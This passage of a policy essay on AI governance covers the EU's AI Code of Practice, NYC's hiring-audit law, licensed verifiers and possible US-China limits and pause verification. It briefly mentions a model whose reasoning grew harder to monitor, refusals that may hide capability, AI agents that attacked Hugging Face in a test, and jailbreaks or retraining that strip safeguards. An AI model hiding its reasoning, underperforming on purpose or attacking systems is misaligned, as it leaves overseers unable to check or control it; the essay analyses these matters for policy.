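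For copyright, the Commission seems to have chosen companies by their behaviour. It wrote to those that had not published a summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions. More than 30 companies received requests, so at least nine of them were not among the 22 on the September list, which includes xAI. But many more companies develop general-purpose models without signing the code, so this doesn't show that non-signatories were more likely than signatories to receive a request. To settle that, the Commission would have to publish how many requests it sent to each group.

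### What happened to the disinformation code

The EU has a longer record with another voluntary code that later gained legal backing. In 2018, Facebook, Google, Twitter and other companies signed a code of practice on disinformation that carried no fines for breaking it. Their promises included making political advertising more transparent, acting against fake accounts and reporting on their progress.

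In 2020, a group of European media regulators found that the platforms had not supplied enough detailed data to check many of their claims, and recommended moving to co-regulation. The Commission's own assessment that year found that platforms applied the code inconsistently and lacked common definitions of basic terms. Wang and colleagues had similar difficulty checking American AI companies' promises to the White House.

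In 2022, 34 signatories agreed on a stronger version of the code, with 44 commitments and more detailed reporting. Twitter, soon renamed X, left in May 2023, seven months after Elon Musk bought it. Leaving the code did not exempt the company from the Digital Services Act, an EU law that began applying to the largest platforms that August and requires them to assess and reduce risks to society, including those from disinformation.

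The Commission opened a formal case against X in December 2023 and fined it €120 million in December 2025. This is a useful precedent for penalising a company that has left a voluntary code, although the fine was for misleading verification badges, a poor archive of advertisements and obstacles to researchers seeking data. The Commission did not fine X for leaving the code or for how it handled disinformation. Clear disclosure duties were apparently easier to enforce than a broad duty to reduce risk, and the AI Act's most important duties for frontier developers are broad.

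The case against X also took two years from its opening to the fine. A case against OpenAI or Anthropic that opened in December 2026 and took as long would end in December 2028, when the model involved would probably be obsolete. The Commission can order changes sooner, but it has not yet used that power against a frontier developer.

In July 2025, the disinformation code became a formal code of conduct under the Digital Services Act, and outside auditors now check whether the largest signatories keep their commitments. Some platforms had weakened their commitments before the change. Google, for example, told the Commission that it would not build fact-checking into its search results or YouTube. The European Digital Media Observatory, an EU-funded network of researchers and fact-checkers, reviewed compliance by Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok in the first half of 2024 and found large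 gaps between what they had promised and what they could show they had done.

The AI code could also lose signatories. The Commission must review it at least every two years and will invite signatories to sign each new version. A company that accepted the Code when nobody could enforce the Act may read the next version more carefully before signing. Losing signatories would do less damage than it did to the disinformation code in its voluntary years, because the legal duties would remain, but the AI Office would have to assess more companies individually.

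### Who decides what is safe enough

Campaigners have complained that companies had too much influence over the AI code. Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying in Brussels, objected during the drafting that developers had separate workshops with the experts in charge. Developers know most about how their models work, so leaving them out would have been foolish, but they also had an interest in a weaker code.

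The Code's defenders can reply that the Commission, not the industry, appointed the people who drafted it. Meta's refusal to sign is also some evidence that companies didn't get everything they wanted, but it isn't very strong, because a company may complain about a rule partly to discourage a stricter one.

A more serious problem is that the Code leaves many crucial decisions to the companies. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that the AI Office has little power over the definitions it uses to enforce the rules. For example, a company has to justify the level of risk it accepts, but it has a lot of freedom to choose that level and decide how much to explain.

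OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra illustrate the difficulty. When a model refuses a dangerous request, testers can't tell whether it was unable to help or merely unwilling. OpenAI cautiously counted refusals as successes, treating the model as capable, but another company could count them as failures and report a safer-looking model. OpenAI also reported that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor, but released the model anyway, relying mainly on its alignment. Better measurement alone would not settle whether that decision was acceptable.

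Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office publish a list of the points at which developers have to make judgement calls. Companies would explain each judgement, so the Office could compare them and challenge any that stood out. She doesn't want regulators to set fixed answers, because the technology changes too quickly.

The Code is less permissive than this criticism may suggest. It states that adequate measures will often have to meet at least the state of the art, unless a company can conclusively rule out systemic risk with less advanced ones. A developer that used an outdated test would have to justify it. The Commission can also run its own tests, which the Accord's auditors can't do unless the company that hired them agrees.

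But running its own tests takes staff and access. An open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, notes that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations and asks for the capacity to verify those declarations, including how much computing power companies use. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier developers. These teams would resemble Anthropic's embedded evaluators, except that the developer would not choose them. The evaluation unit has 36 people, so it could not do this at many companies at once.

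### Whether companies might keep their products out of Europe

A developer can avoid the AI Act for a particular model by not offering that model in the EU. In 2024, Meta withheld some of its multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from the EU because it considered European regulation unpredictable. That dispute was mainly about data protection, so it shows that developers can act on threats to withhold models, but not that the AI Act would cause them to do so.

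Most leading Western developers have so far signed the Code and kept selling in Europe. They have good reason to, because they do much of the work of documenting and testing a model only once, while European sales bring in revenue every year. They can also reuse that work in other countries, so the Act may make models safer for customers outside Europe. A small developer with few European customers could reasonably decide otherwise. Companies may also quietly delay individual models. When journalists asked which versions of the companies' models were available in the EU, the Commission would not comment, according to Cornelißen.

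When a developer withholds a model from Europe, European hospitals and banks lose the chance to use it, but the model also can't make biased decisions about their patients or borrowers. Withholding does much less to protect Europeans from cyberattacks, because a model available only in the United States can still attack a computer in Paris. So can an unreleased model that its developer is still testing.

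## Standards and purchasing rules for organisations that use AI

Most organisations that use AI buy tools rather than train models. Hospitals, banks, employers, utilities and public agencies choose what to use these tools for and how far to trust them. If Kapoor and colleagues are right that organisations set the pace at which AI changes society, the rules for these users matter a great deal.

Holdouts should also do less damage here because, as in the easiest of the formal models, a careful hospital protects its own patients whether or not other hospitals test their tools.

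That argument assumes that a careful organisation can protect itself, which is harder when everyone depends on the same suppliers. Larry Clinton, head of the industry group Internet Security Alliance, describes a study by security chiefs from defence, energy, finance, healthcare and IT. One of its themes is correlated risk, the risk that many organisations fail together because they share a vendor, a cloud service or an AI model.

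Suppose 100 hospitals each face a 1 percent chance a year that their diagnostic software fails badly. If they all use different software, it fails at about one hospital a year, and neighbouring hospitals can take that hospital's patients. If they all use the same software, it fails about once a century, but at all 100 hospitals at once. Each hospital's risk is 1 percent a year either way, so a hospital that looks only at itself will not notice the difference.

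Linked infrastructure causes a similar problem. A careful hospital still depends on a power company whose AI it can't audit. Clinton argues that much of the benefit of a company's security goes to its partners and its sector, which don't pay for it. Small utilities and banks face the same threats as large ones but have less money to deal with them. These organisations face Olson's free-rider problem again.

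The argument also assumes that an organisation suffers when it is careless. A hospital that misdiagnoses people may lose lawsuits, and its patients may go elsewhere. But when an employer's software wrongly rejects a qualified applicant, the employer and the applicant may never find out.

### Standards that check the process

The best-known American standard is the AI Risk Management Framework from the standards agency NIST. OECD's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes it as voluntary and non-binding. The framework divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. A bank can use it to decide who is responsible for a lending model and how to test the model, but NIST does not certify organisations that follow the framework.

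Organisations can be certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from December 2023. An organisation sets up a system for managing AI risks, which includes assessing how its AI could affect people, and an accredited body audits that system. A certificate typically lasts three years, with a check every year (*Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, 2026). Since July 2025, another standard, ISO/IEC 42006, has set competence requirements for the certifiers (ISO, 2025).

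The certificate covers the organisation's process, not its products. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that it does not attest that any particular system is "safe, lawful or fair". A hospital could have an excellent procedure for reviewing AI tools and still buy a bad one. The certificate also does not create a legal presumption that its holder complies with the EU's AI Act. That presumption will come from meeting separate European standards, which are still in draft, although a certified company will already have done much of the work.

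Singapore's AI Verify, which the government launched in 2022, comes closer to examining the product. It combines software that tests a model for properties such as fairness with questions about how the company manages the model. But it sets no pass mark, so the buyer has to judge whether the results are good enough.

The Coalition for Health AI, an American group whose members include hospitals and technology companies, has designed a "model card" on which developers state what a tool is for, how they tested it and what its limits are. The card could save a small hospital a lot of work. But it relies on the developer's own account, and a tool that did well on one hospital's patients may do worse on another's, so the card does not replace a local test.

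There is some evidence that organisations are adopting AI standards. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) presents survey results in which 36 percent of organisations named ISO/IEC 42001 as an influence on their responsible AI practices, and 33 percent named the NIST framework. The share of businesses with no responsible AI policy fell from 24 to 11 percent in a year.

However, being influenced by a standard is much less demanding than passing an audit. *LAAF* (2026), a proposed accountability framework for AI applications, calls the evidence on adoption of ISO/IEC 42001 "thin" because accredited certification began only in 2024–2025. According to Global STD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025), ISO's 2024 survey counted certificates for 16 standards, including 676,232 for ISO 14001, but ISO/IEC 42001 was not among them.

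None of these figures measures whether patients, borrowers or employees are better off. IAPP's *A view from DC* notes that more organisations now report that their AI policies improved business outcomes, but these are the organisations' own impressions. Factories certified to ISO 14001 spent less time breaking pollution rules, which offers some hope for AI standards. Researchers could establish this only because inspectors also recorded violations at uncertified factories. A similar study of ISO/IEC 42001 would need records of AI failures at organisations with and without the certificate.

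### Pressure from buyers and insurers

A large buyer can reward companies that meet a voluntary standard by buying only from them. Clinton wants the US government to buy AI only from suppliers that follow recognised security practices, such as the NIST framework combined with secure design. This would put pressure on suppliers without regulating them, and they might then sell the same safer products to everyone else.

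Purchasing rules serve whatever aims the buyer has. In July 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met his administration's standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. The order shows the government is willing to put conditions on the AI it buys, but does little to make a hospital's tools safer.

A public body also has to know which AI tools it uses. New York City relies on its agencies to report their own, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026). The city's annual report in March listed a record number of tools, which could mean that agencies are using more AI or that they have become better at reporting it. Purchasing conditions won't cover any tool that an agency adopts without telling anyone, such as a feature added in an update to its existing software.

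Insurers could reward careful users with lower premiums, much as nuclear insurers take account of INPO's inspections. But Hadfield and Freedman, in *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, argue that insurers can't price the risk until governments settle who is liable when AI causes harm. Correlated risk adds to the problem, because an insurer covering the 100 hospitals can easily pay for one failure a year, but 100 at once might bankrupt it. Clinton therefore proposes that the government back the insurers when a widely used model fails. This guarantee would make insurance easier to offer, but it could also give insurers less reason to steer customers away from the most popular model.

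### New York's law on hiring software

Organisations can refuse purchasing and insurance conditions, but New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* is mandatory, at least on paper, for employers that use certain automated tools to screen candidates for jobs or promotion. They must have an independent auditor check the tools for bias every year, publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tools. Enforcement began on 5 July 2023, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *DCWP AEDT FAQ*. Penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

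The audit compares how often a tool favours different groups. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 100 men and 100 women apply for a job and the tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The selection rates are 50 and 40 percent, so the women's "impact ratio" is 40 ÷ 50 = 0.8. Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. The city's law sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination would still apply.

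In the autumn of 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched for these audits as if they were looking for work. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, checking its website and its pages on two job sites. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, report what they found:

| | Employers | Published an audit | Published a notice to candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
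| Not advertising there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

The students could have missed some documents, and they could not see notices that employers sent only to applicants. The sample also leaned towards companies that hire Cornell graduates. Even so, a published audit is not much use to applicants if a determined one can't find it in half an hour.

These numbers do not show that the other 373 employers broke the law, because many of them may not have been subject to it. Under the city's rules, the law covers a tool only if the employer does one of the following:

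- relies on the tool's output alone
- gives that output more weight than any other single criterion
- uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way, such as a recruiter's judgement

Each employer decides for itself whether it meets this test and does not have to explain its decision to anyone. Two companies could use identical software, with one giving the software's score 51 percent of the weight and the recruiter's opinion 49 percent, and the other doing the reverse. Only the first would need an audit, and an outsider could not tell the companies apart. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' follow-up questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

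Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". When an employer has published nothing, outsiders can't tell whether it is breaking the law, has no such tool, or has decided that the law doesn't cover its tool. The law was binding, but an employer could stay out of it almost as easily as Microsoft stayed out of the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

Employers also had a reason to stay out, because a published audit with a poor result could help a rejected applicant or a federal agency sue them. The city's maximum penalty for one violation lasting a whole year is $547,500, and a discrimination case can cost much more. Auditors told researchers in a related study that some clients had paid for an audit of a tool the law covered and then declined to publish the results.

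The published results look suspiciously good. Only nine of 386 impact ratios fell below 0.8, although auditors said in their experience many, if not most, tools on the market fail that test. Selective publication would produce this pattern, but the study could not prove it was the cause.

Gerchick and colleagues searched until November 2024 and found 44 reports covering 116 audits, with audits for only about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies. They also found that missing information about applicants could change the results. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, but another 40 applicants did not state their sex. Without those 40, the women's rate divided by the men's is a comfortable 0.9. In the worst case, which readers can't rule out from the published audit, all 40 were women whom the tool rejected. The rate for women would then be 45 out of 140, and the ratio would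 fall to about 0.64.

### What the city's inspectors missed

In a December 2025 review of the law's first two years, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city agency in charge relied mainly on complaints, but 75 percent of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the agency. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* recounts one case in which the hotline told the caller to take the complaint to the employer.

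The agency had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations. All 32 had published audits, so neither review shows how many of the companies that hadn't published one should have.

The agency replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but it would have been unlikely to see any when it received so few complaints. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but refused to study why complaints were so few or to set up a process for finding violations without them. The Comptroller considered such a process lawful, whereas Wright and colleagues read the law as giving the agency no power to look for violations on its own.

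Enforcement may become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to list their automated hiring tools and reports that the agency has a more aggressive commissioner, a larger budget and more staff. The commissioner can issue subpoenas, so the agency might be able to make a silent employer explain itself.

A clearer law would achieve more than extra inspectors. Wright and colleagues would have the law cover any tool that scores or ranks applicants, whatever weight the employer says it gives the score, and would collect the audits in one public place. The city could also require an employer that claims an exemption to file its reasons. Similarly, developers that reject the EU's Code of Practice must still show how they comply with the AI Act.

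Nobody knows whether Local Law 144 has reduced discrimination. It may have changed some behaviour. One company told the researchers that it has stopped using automated hiring tools for jobs in New York, though it still uses them elsewhere. Human recruiters now assess its New York applicants. They may be more or less biased than the software, and the law does not require anyone to audit them.

### Licensed companies that certify AI

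New York let employers choose and pay their own auditors, and did little to check the auditors' work. Hadfield and Freedman propose a more elaborate system. Hadfield is a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Freedman runs Fathom, an organisation that promotes the idea. It would work as follows:

1. The government decides what outcomes it wants, such as a limit on the risk that a chatbot encourages self-harm.
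2. Private bodies, called independent verification organisations, apply for licences by showing how they would test for those outcomes.
3. A developer submits its AI to one of them, which designs and runs the tests.
4. The government can revoke a verifier's licence if the verifier misled it, lost its independence or let its methods go out of date.

Developers would volunteer for verification because it would help them in court. Under a bill introduced in Ohio, a verified developer would receive a "rebuttable presumption", meaning the court would assume it had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. This protection is weaker than immunity, but gathering that proof may be expensive for someone with no access to the company's records. Insurers and large buyers could add other rewards. For example, a hospital might buy only verified tools.

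The argument for the system is that officials would decide how much risk the public should bear, while private verifiers would supply the technical knowledge that officials lack and compete to invent better tests. American finance already has a similar arrangement, in which a private body, FINRA, regulates thousands of brokerage firms under the supervision of a government agency.

Competition may also draw customers from strict verifiers to lenient ones. If every licensed verifier's approval brings the same protection in court, a developer has reason to choose the one most likely to approve its product, and the more valuable the protection, the stronger that reason. Hadfield and Freedman also suggest that countries could accept verification by a body licensed anywhere in a trusted network. That would help states that can't run a licensing system, but it would let developers look for lenient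 governments as well as lenient verifiers.

The main safeguard against lenient verifiers is the threat of losing their licence. To use it, the government has to notice when a verifier has become lenient, which takes some of the expertise it hired verifiers to provide. It would need less expertise than the verifiers, though, because officials could repeat a sample of the tests instead of testing every model.

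Evidence from pollution control suggests that how auditors are chosen, paid and checked strongly affects how truthfully they report. Wright and colleagues cite a field experiment in India by Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013). Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported that pollution was within the legal limit when it was not. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck a sample of their readings. Those auditors reported far more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution. A licensing law for AI verifiers could copy all three measures. Developers could then no longer choose their verifier, so fewer might volunteer unless they valued the protection in court more than an easy test.

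## Agreements between states when rivals stay out

A licensing law can bind every company that sells AI to a country's hospitals, but it can't bind a foreign government. States that want limits on each other's AI have to negotiate them, and any state can refuse. Amodei made coordination with authoritarian governments the last of his three steps. Huamani and Chan report how he ranked four possible agreements, from the most feasible to the least:

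| Agreement | What a holdout gains | What members give up | How others might notice a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ban on narrow, obviously dangerous uses | Little, unless it wants the weapon | Almost nothing | By testing products, but not secret programmes |
| Tests before release | Lower costs and a few weeks | The same costs and weeks | By testing the model once it is out |
| A speed limit on AI that improves itself | Perhaps a few months of progress | Some speed | Mainly from inside the company |
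| A full pause | Possibly the lead | Most new capabilities | By tracking chips and inspecting data centres |

### What states have signed so far

The first international AI summit, at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, produced a declaration with 28 signatories that focused heavily on safety, according to the technology news site MeriTalk. At the Paris summit in February 2025, around 60 countries, including China, signed a statement, but the United States and Britain refused. Their reasons were almost opposite, so no single change to the text would have satisfied both. Vice President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation, while the British government said the text lacked practical detail on global governance and did not deal properly with national security.

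A year later, more than 80 countries signed the New Delhi Declaration, including the United States, Britain, China, Russia and Iran. It is non-binding and stresses "industry-led voluntary measures", which suits the Trump administration. It would not oblige a signatory to act if one of its companies were about to release a dangerous model. In Barrett's model, too, agreements with wide participation can achieve little.

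China's *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) supports testing AI according to risk, but also asserts every country's equal right to develop AI and opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct others. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, Xi Jinping called for AI to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). He also urged countries to keep technology development open. China therefore seems willing to discuss safety, but its idea of a fair agreement conflicts with American limits on the chips it can buy.

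European officials hope that American politics will make a wider deal possible. Uuk summarises a Financial Times report that the EU renewed its push for a global pact after Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections, helped by voters' worries about AI and data centres. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, is pursuing the pact through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI. But the American president negotiates treaties, and ratifying one takes two-thirds of the Senate. The new Congress could more easily pass rules for American companies, though those would probably still need Trump's signature.

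### Bans on dangerous uses

The easiest agreement Amodei describes would ban practices such as using AI to make biological weapons or letting customers do so. Most governments have little reason to refuse, since an engineered disease could kill their own people. Detecting a breach would be harder than getting governments to agree, because outsiders can test a commercial model by asking it for forbidden help but can't test one in a secret weapons laboratory. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 convention against biological weapons, which has no inspectors, but secretly ran a large biological weapons programme.

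The United States and China have agreed on one narrow limit on military AI. After the Shenzhen summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi wanted humans involved in any military decision that uses AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side is to launch a major military operation without human involvement. Xi and President Biden reached a similar understanding about nuclear weapons in 2024.

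In *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, Udinmwen (2026) points out that neither side has explained how the pledge will work. It is unclear what makes an operation "major", or whether an officer who approves a hundred computer-chosen targets in an hour counts as involved. The country under attack could not tell whether a human had made the decision, so a state that secretly automated it might gain speed in battle with little fear of exposure.

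A ban on certain uses of a model relies on a company that can refuse requests or close accounts. Such a ban is harder to enforce for open-weight models, because someone who has downloaded one can retrain it until it stops refusing, and its developer never sees the requests.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper that argues for a larger American lead, criticizes Chinese labs for often releasing models with dangerous uses as open weights. It cites a US government test in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models. The DeepSeek model dates from 2025, and Anthropic competes with DeepSeek. The comparison also matters less than it seems for open-weight models, because a determined user can remove the safeguards from American ones too.

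No agreement can recall a model's weights once people have copied them. If the best open-weight models are six months behind the best closed ones, an ability that first appears in January will be available to anyone by July, whatever states have agreed about its use. Negotiators could instead limit the publication of the most capable models, but other countries benefit from open-weight models. A hospital can run one without sending patient records abroad, and a country without a frontier developer can use one without depending on an American or Chinese company. The problem may shrink without a treaty, since Anthropic thinks Chinese labs are starting to keep their best models to themselves.

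### Tests before release

Under the next agreement on the list, states would test models before release for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, perhaps through a global standards body. A holdout would save some money and time by skipping the tests. Others could test its model after release, but that would be too late for an open-weight model, and they could not test a model that a company used only internally.

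China already has some of the regulatory machinery. Since 2023, it has required security assessments for many public chatbots before launch, though mainly to control political content. According to Anthropic's paper, only three of 13 top Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results by 2025. The labs may do more testing than they publish. The study of the White House commitments had the same limitation, because American companies could get credit only for what they disclosed.

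During Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the US and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). Bessent later said he expected the two governments to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Neither government has promised to use the other's practices, and the summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026).

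The incident channel could still prevent a disaster. Suppose American AI agents like those that attacked Hugging Face broke into a Chinese power company during a test. The Chinese government might take this for a military attack, and a quick explanation could stop it from retaliating. Officials are more likely to believe an explanation from people they already talk to. But using the channel doesn't require either country to slow down or share secrets, so their agreement on it is weak evidence that they would accept a limit that does.

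Trump doubts he needs an agreement. Days after the September summit, he said of cooperating with China, "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading," as Rugaber and colleagues report. In Shenzhen, he vowed to oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate AI (Castillo and Kurtenbach, 2026, *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics*). On present evidence, the United States could also be a holdout, though Americans usually discuss China as the likely one.

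### A speed limit on AI that improves itself

Amodei argues that slowing AI's self-improvement from extremely fast to fairly fast would give up little strategic advantage and might make the process much safer. Lifland's estimate for the waiting period gives some support to the claim about strategic advantage, because a country that ignored the rule would gain only about two months on one that obeyed it. If America led by six months, it could obey the rule and still be ahead. But Gan found that such a rule can raise the worldwide risk if the country that is behind keeps racing.

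Amodei compares a speed limit on AI to Cold War treaties that capped missiles but left each side able to deter the other. Satellites let each side count the other's missile silos, but they can't show when a company starts using a new model for research. The 1972 American-Soviet agreement limited missile launchers but not warheads, so both sides put more warheads on each missile. A limit on whatever is easiest to count may likewise lead AI developers to improve something else.

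A cap on new data centres would be easier to check. Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, a blog post, proposes that the United States and China limit how many gigawatts of capacity they add, because self-improving AI will need a lot of it. Each side could watch the other's construction sites by satellite. But existing data centres could keep training models, and newer chips would do more computation with the same electricity. The cap would also restrict computing for hospitals and banks that have nothing to do with self-improving AI.

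The think tank IFP recommends using the US-China dialogue to write joint guidelines for rapid capability growth and to prepare ways of verifying them. Engineers from both countries could test inspection methods before either government had to accept a limit, when a failure would do much less harm than the failure of a treaty.

### A full pause and how to check it

A holdout has the most to gain from a pause, so the states that join one need the best evidence that everyone is complying. These states have little trust in each other. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that Anthropic had reportedly filed for a stock market listing, at a valuation approaching $1 trillion, only days before it called for a slowdown. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* relies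 heavily on verification because its members would not trust one another.

Inspectors could verify limits on training in four steps:

1. The few factories that make advanced AI chips register each one with a serial number.
2. Owners declare where they keep their chips and report any that they move or sell.
3. Inspectors visit the data centres and look for a random sample of the registered chips.
4. They check what the chips have been doing.

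Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposed a way to carry out the last step. Chips would occasionally record a fingerprint of the model they were training. The owner would later give its training records to inspectors, who would repeat small parts of the training to see whether the fingerprints matched.

Sampling can work well for registered chips. Suppose a data centre declares 100,000 chips but has secretly moved 1,000 of them elsewhere. An inspector who looks for 300 randomly chosen chips has a 95 percent chance of finding that at least one is missing.

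How much those 1,000 chips matter depends on the limit. An Nvidia H100 can do roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training. At that rate, 1,000 of them would reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations in about 29 days, but would take about eight years to reach 10²⁶, the threshold in California's law. A stricter limit gives more protection but requires inspectors to find much smaller groups of chips.

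The method has several known gaps:

- Sampling can't reveal chips that nobody registered, including smuggled ones, old ones and any from a hidden factory.
- In some newer training methods, a model attempts many tasks and learns from its successes, so much of the work looks like ordinary use.
- A developer can divide training among several small sites.
- Better algorithms reduce the number of chips a developer needs.
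- Someone can carry a finished model out of a data centre on a small storage device.

Inspectors could also learn commercial or military secrets, and a similar fear obstructed the test ban talks during the 1958 moratorium. Fingerprints would help because inspectors would not need to copy the whole model. But both countries would have to trust the chips that recorded the fingerprints, and American companies design most of the best chips.

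### Slowing down those who refuse

The United States is already trying to hold China back without an agreement, by restricting sales of the best AI chips and the machines for making them. Bessent told CNBC that Nvidia's second-tier H200 was the most advanced chip Chinese buyers could get with a licence, and that they had ordered few because China was trying to develop its own. He thought Chinese chipmaking was probably many years behind. Anthropic cites an analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's plans that put the total computing power of Huawei's 2026 chip output at 4 percent of Nvidia's.

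Chinese companies could get round the sales restrictions by renting Nvidia chips in other countries. AsiaOne reports that on 16 November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department took steps to restrict chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies can rent computing power.

The other main target is distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model a huge number of questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. This takes far less research than working out how to produce those answers independently. Anthropic accuses Chinese labs of "large-scale distillation attacks" on American models, and says that many people in Congress and the Trump administration want to curb them. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. The companies can block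 suspicious accounts, but a customer who spreads the questions over thousands of accounts is hard to distinguish from ordinary users.

Some evidence suggests that the chip controls slow Chinese developers. According to Anthropic, top Chinese labs say a shortage of computing power, which they blame on export controls, is one of the main constraints on improving their models. Anthropic also quotes a Chinese cloud executive who called the effect of getting American chips "huge, really huge".

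These opinions come from people with a stake in the matter. Chinese labs want American chips, so they have a reason to stress the shortage, and Anthropic wants tighter controls. Chinese labs have also stayed fairly close to the frontier through several years of controls. Anthropic attributes this to loopholes and distillation, but also to the labs' talent, which export controls can't remove. If the new restrictions stop Chinese companies from renting the best chips abroad and the gap still doesn't widen during 2027, the case for chip controls will look much weaker.

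Export controls may also make an agreement harder. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* criticises the belief, common among American policymakers, that whoever first builds something like AGI wins. If the Chinese government thinks the United States is trying to win such a contest, it has reason to treat a proposed pause as part of the same effort. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, lists chips and export controls among the big issues that Trump and Xi left unresolved in their talks.

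China can also retaliate. In 2025 it responded to American tariffs by restricting exports of rare earths, minerals that manufacturers need for many electronic products, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Nordhaus assumed that outsiders would not retaliate against his climate club.

The controls also lack a feature of the Montreal Protocol, which let a country escape the trade bans by following the rules. They may slow China down, but they don't reward it with Nvidia's best chips for testing its models or admitting inspectors. An offer to relax some of the controls in return for verified limits would give China a reason to join. If China cheated, the United States could stop future sales but could not easily get back the chips it had already sold.

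Anthropic argues that safety talks are most likely to succeed when the United States has a large lead, because close competition pushes both countries to cut corners. *Racing to the precipice* gives some support to the claim that close competition has this effect. But Trump gave America's lead as his reason for not wanting to cooperate. A bigger lead might make China more willing to sign an agreement but the United States less willing.

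### How long members could slow down

In May 2026, Anthropic estimated the American lead to be "at least several months" and stressed that such estimates are uncertain. Six months is a reasonable central figure, since Scher and colleagues think the nearest Chinese company would take about that long to catch up. That is a substantial difference in ability, because on METR's trend, six months of progress roughly triples the length of the software tasks a model can complete.

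Starting from a six-month lead, the time before Chinese developers catch up depends on how fast each side moves:

| | United States pauses | United States at quarter speed | United States at half speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| China at full speed | 6 months | 8 months | 12 months |
| China at half speed | 12 months | 24 months | It never catches up |

The times are proportional to the lead, so a three-month lead would halve them and a 12-month lead would double them. The bottom row shows the times if American controls halved the speed of every Chinese developer, which is a generous assumption. The top row could be too pessimistic, because Chinese developers would have less to copy. But a single theft of an American model could end the lead immediately.

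If the controls did halve China's speed, the United States could slow to a quarter of its normal speed for 24 months. American developers would make six months of normal progress in that time, which would delay the frontier by 18 months. That delay is within the year or two that Amodei wants, and it would not require China's consent. But the United States would have lost its whole lead by the end. To stay three months ahead, it could keep to quarter speed for only 12 months, which would delay the frontier by nine months.

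Anthropic thinks tighter controls and action against distillation could give the United States a lead of 12 to 24 months over China. If China continued at full speed, the United States could pause completely for nine months with a 12-month lead, or 21 months with a 24-month lead, and still be three months ahead. But Anthropic hoped to see this lead by 2028, and AI could become dangerous before then.
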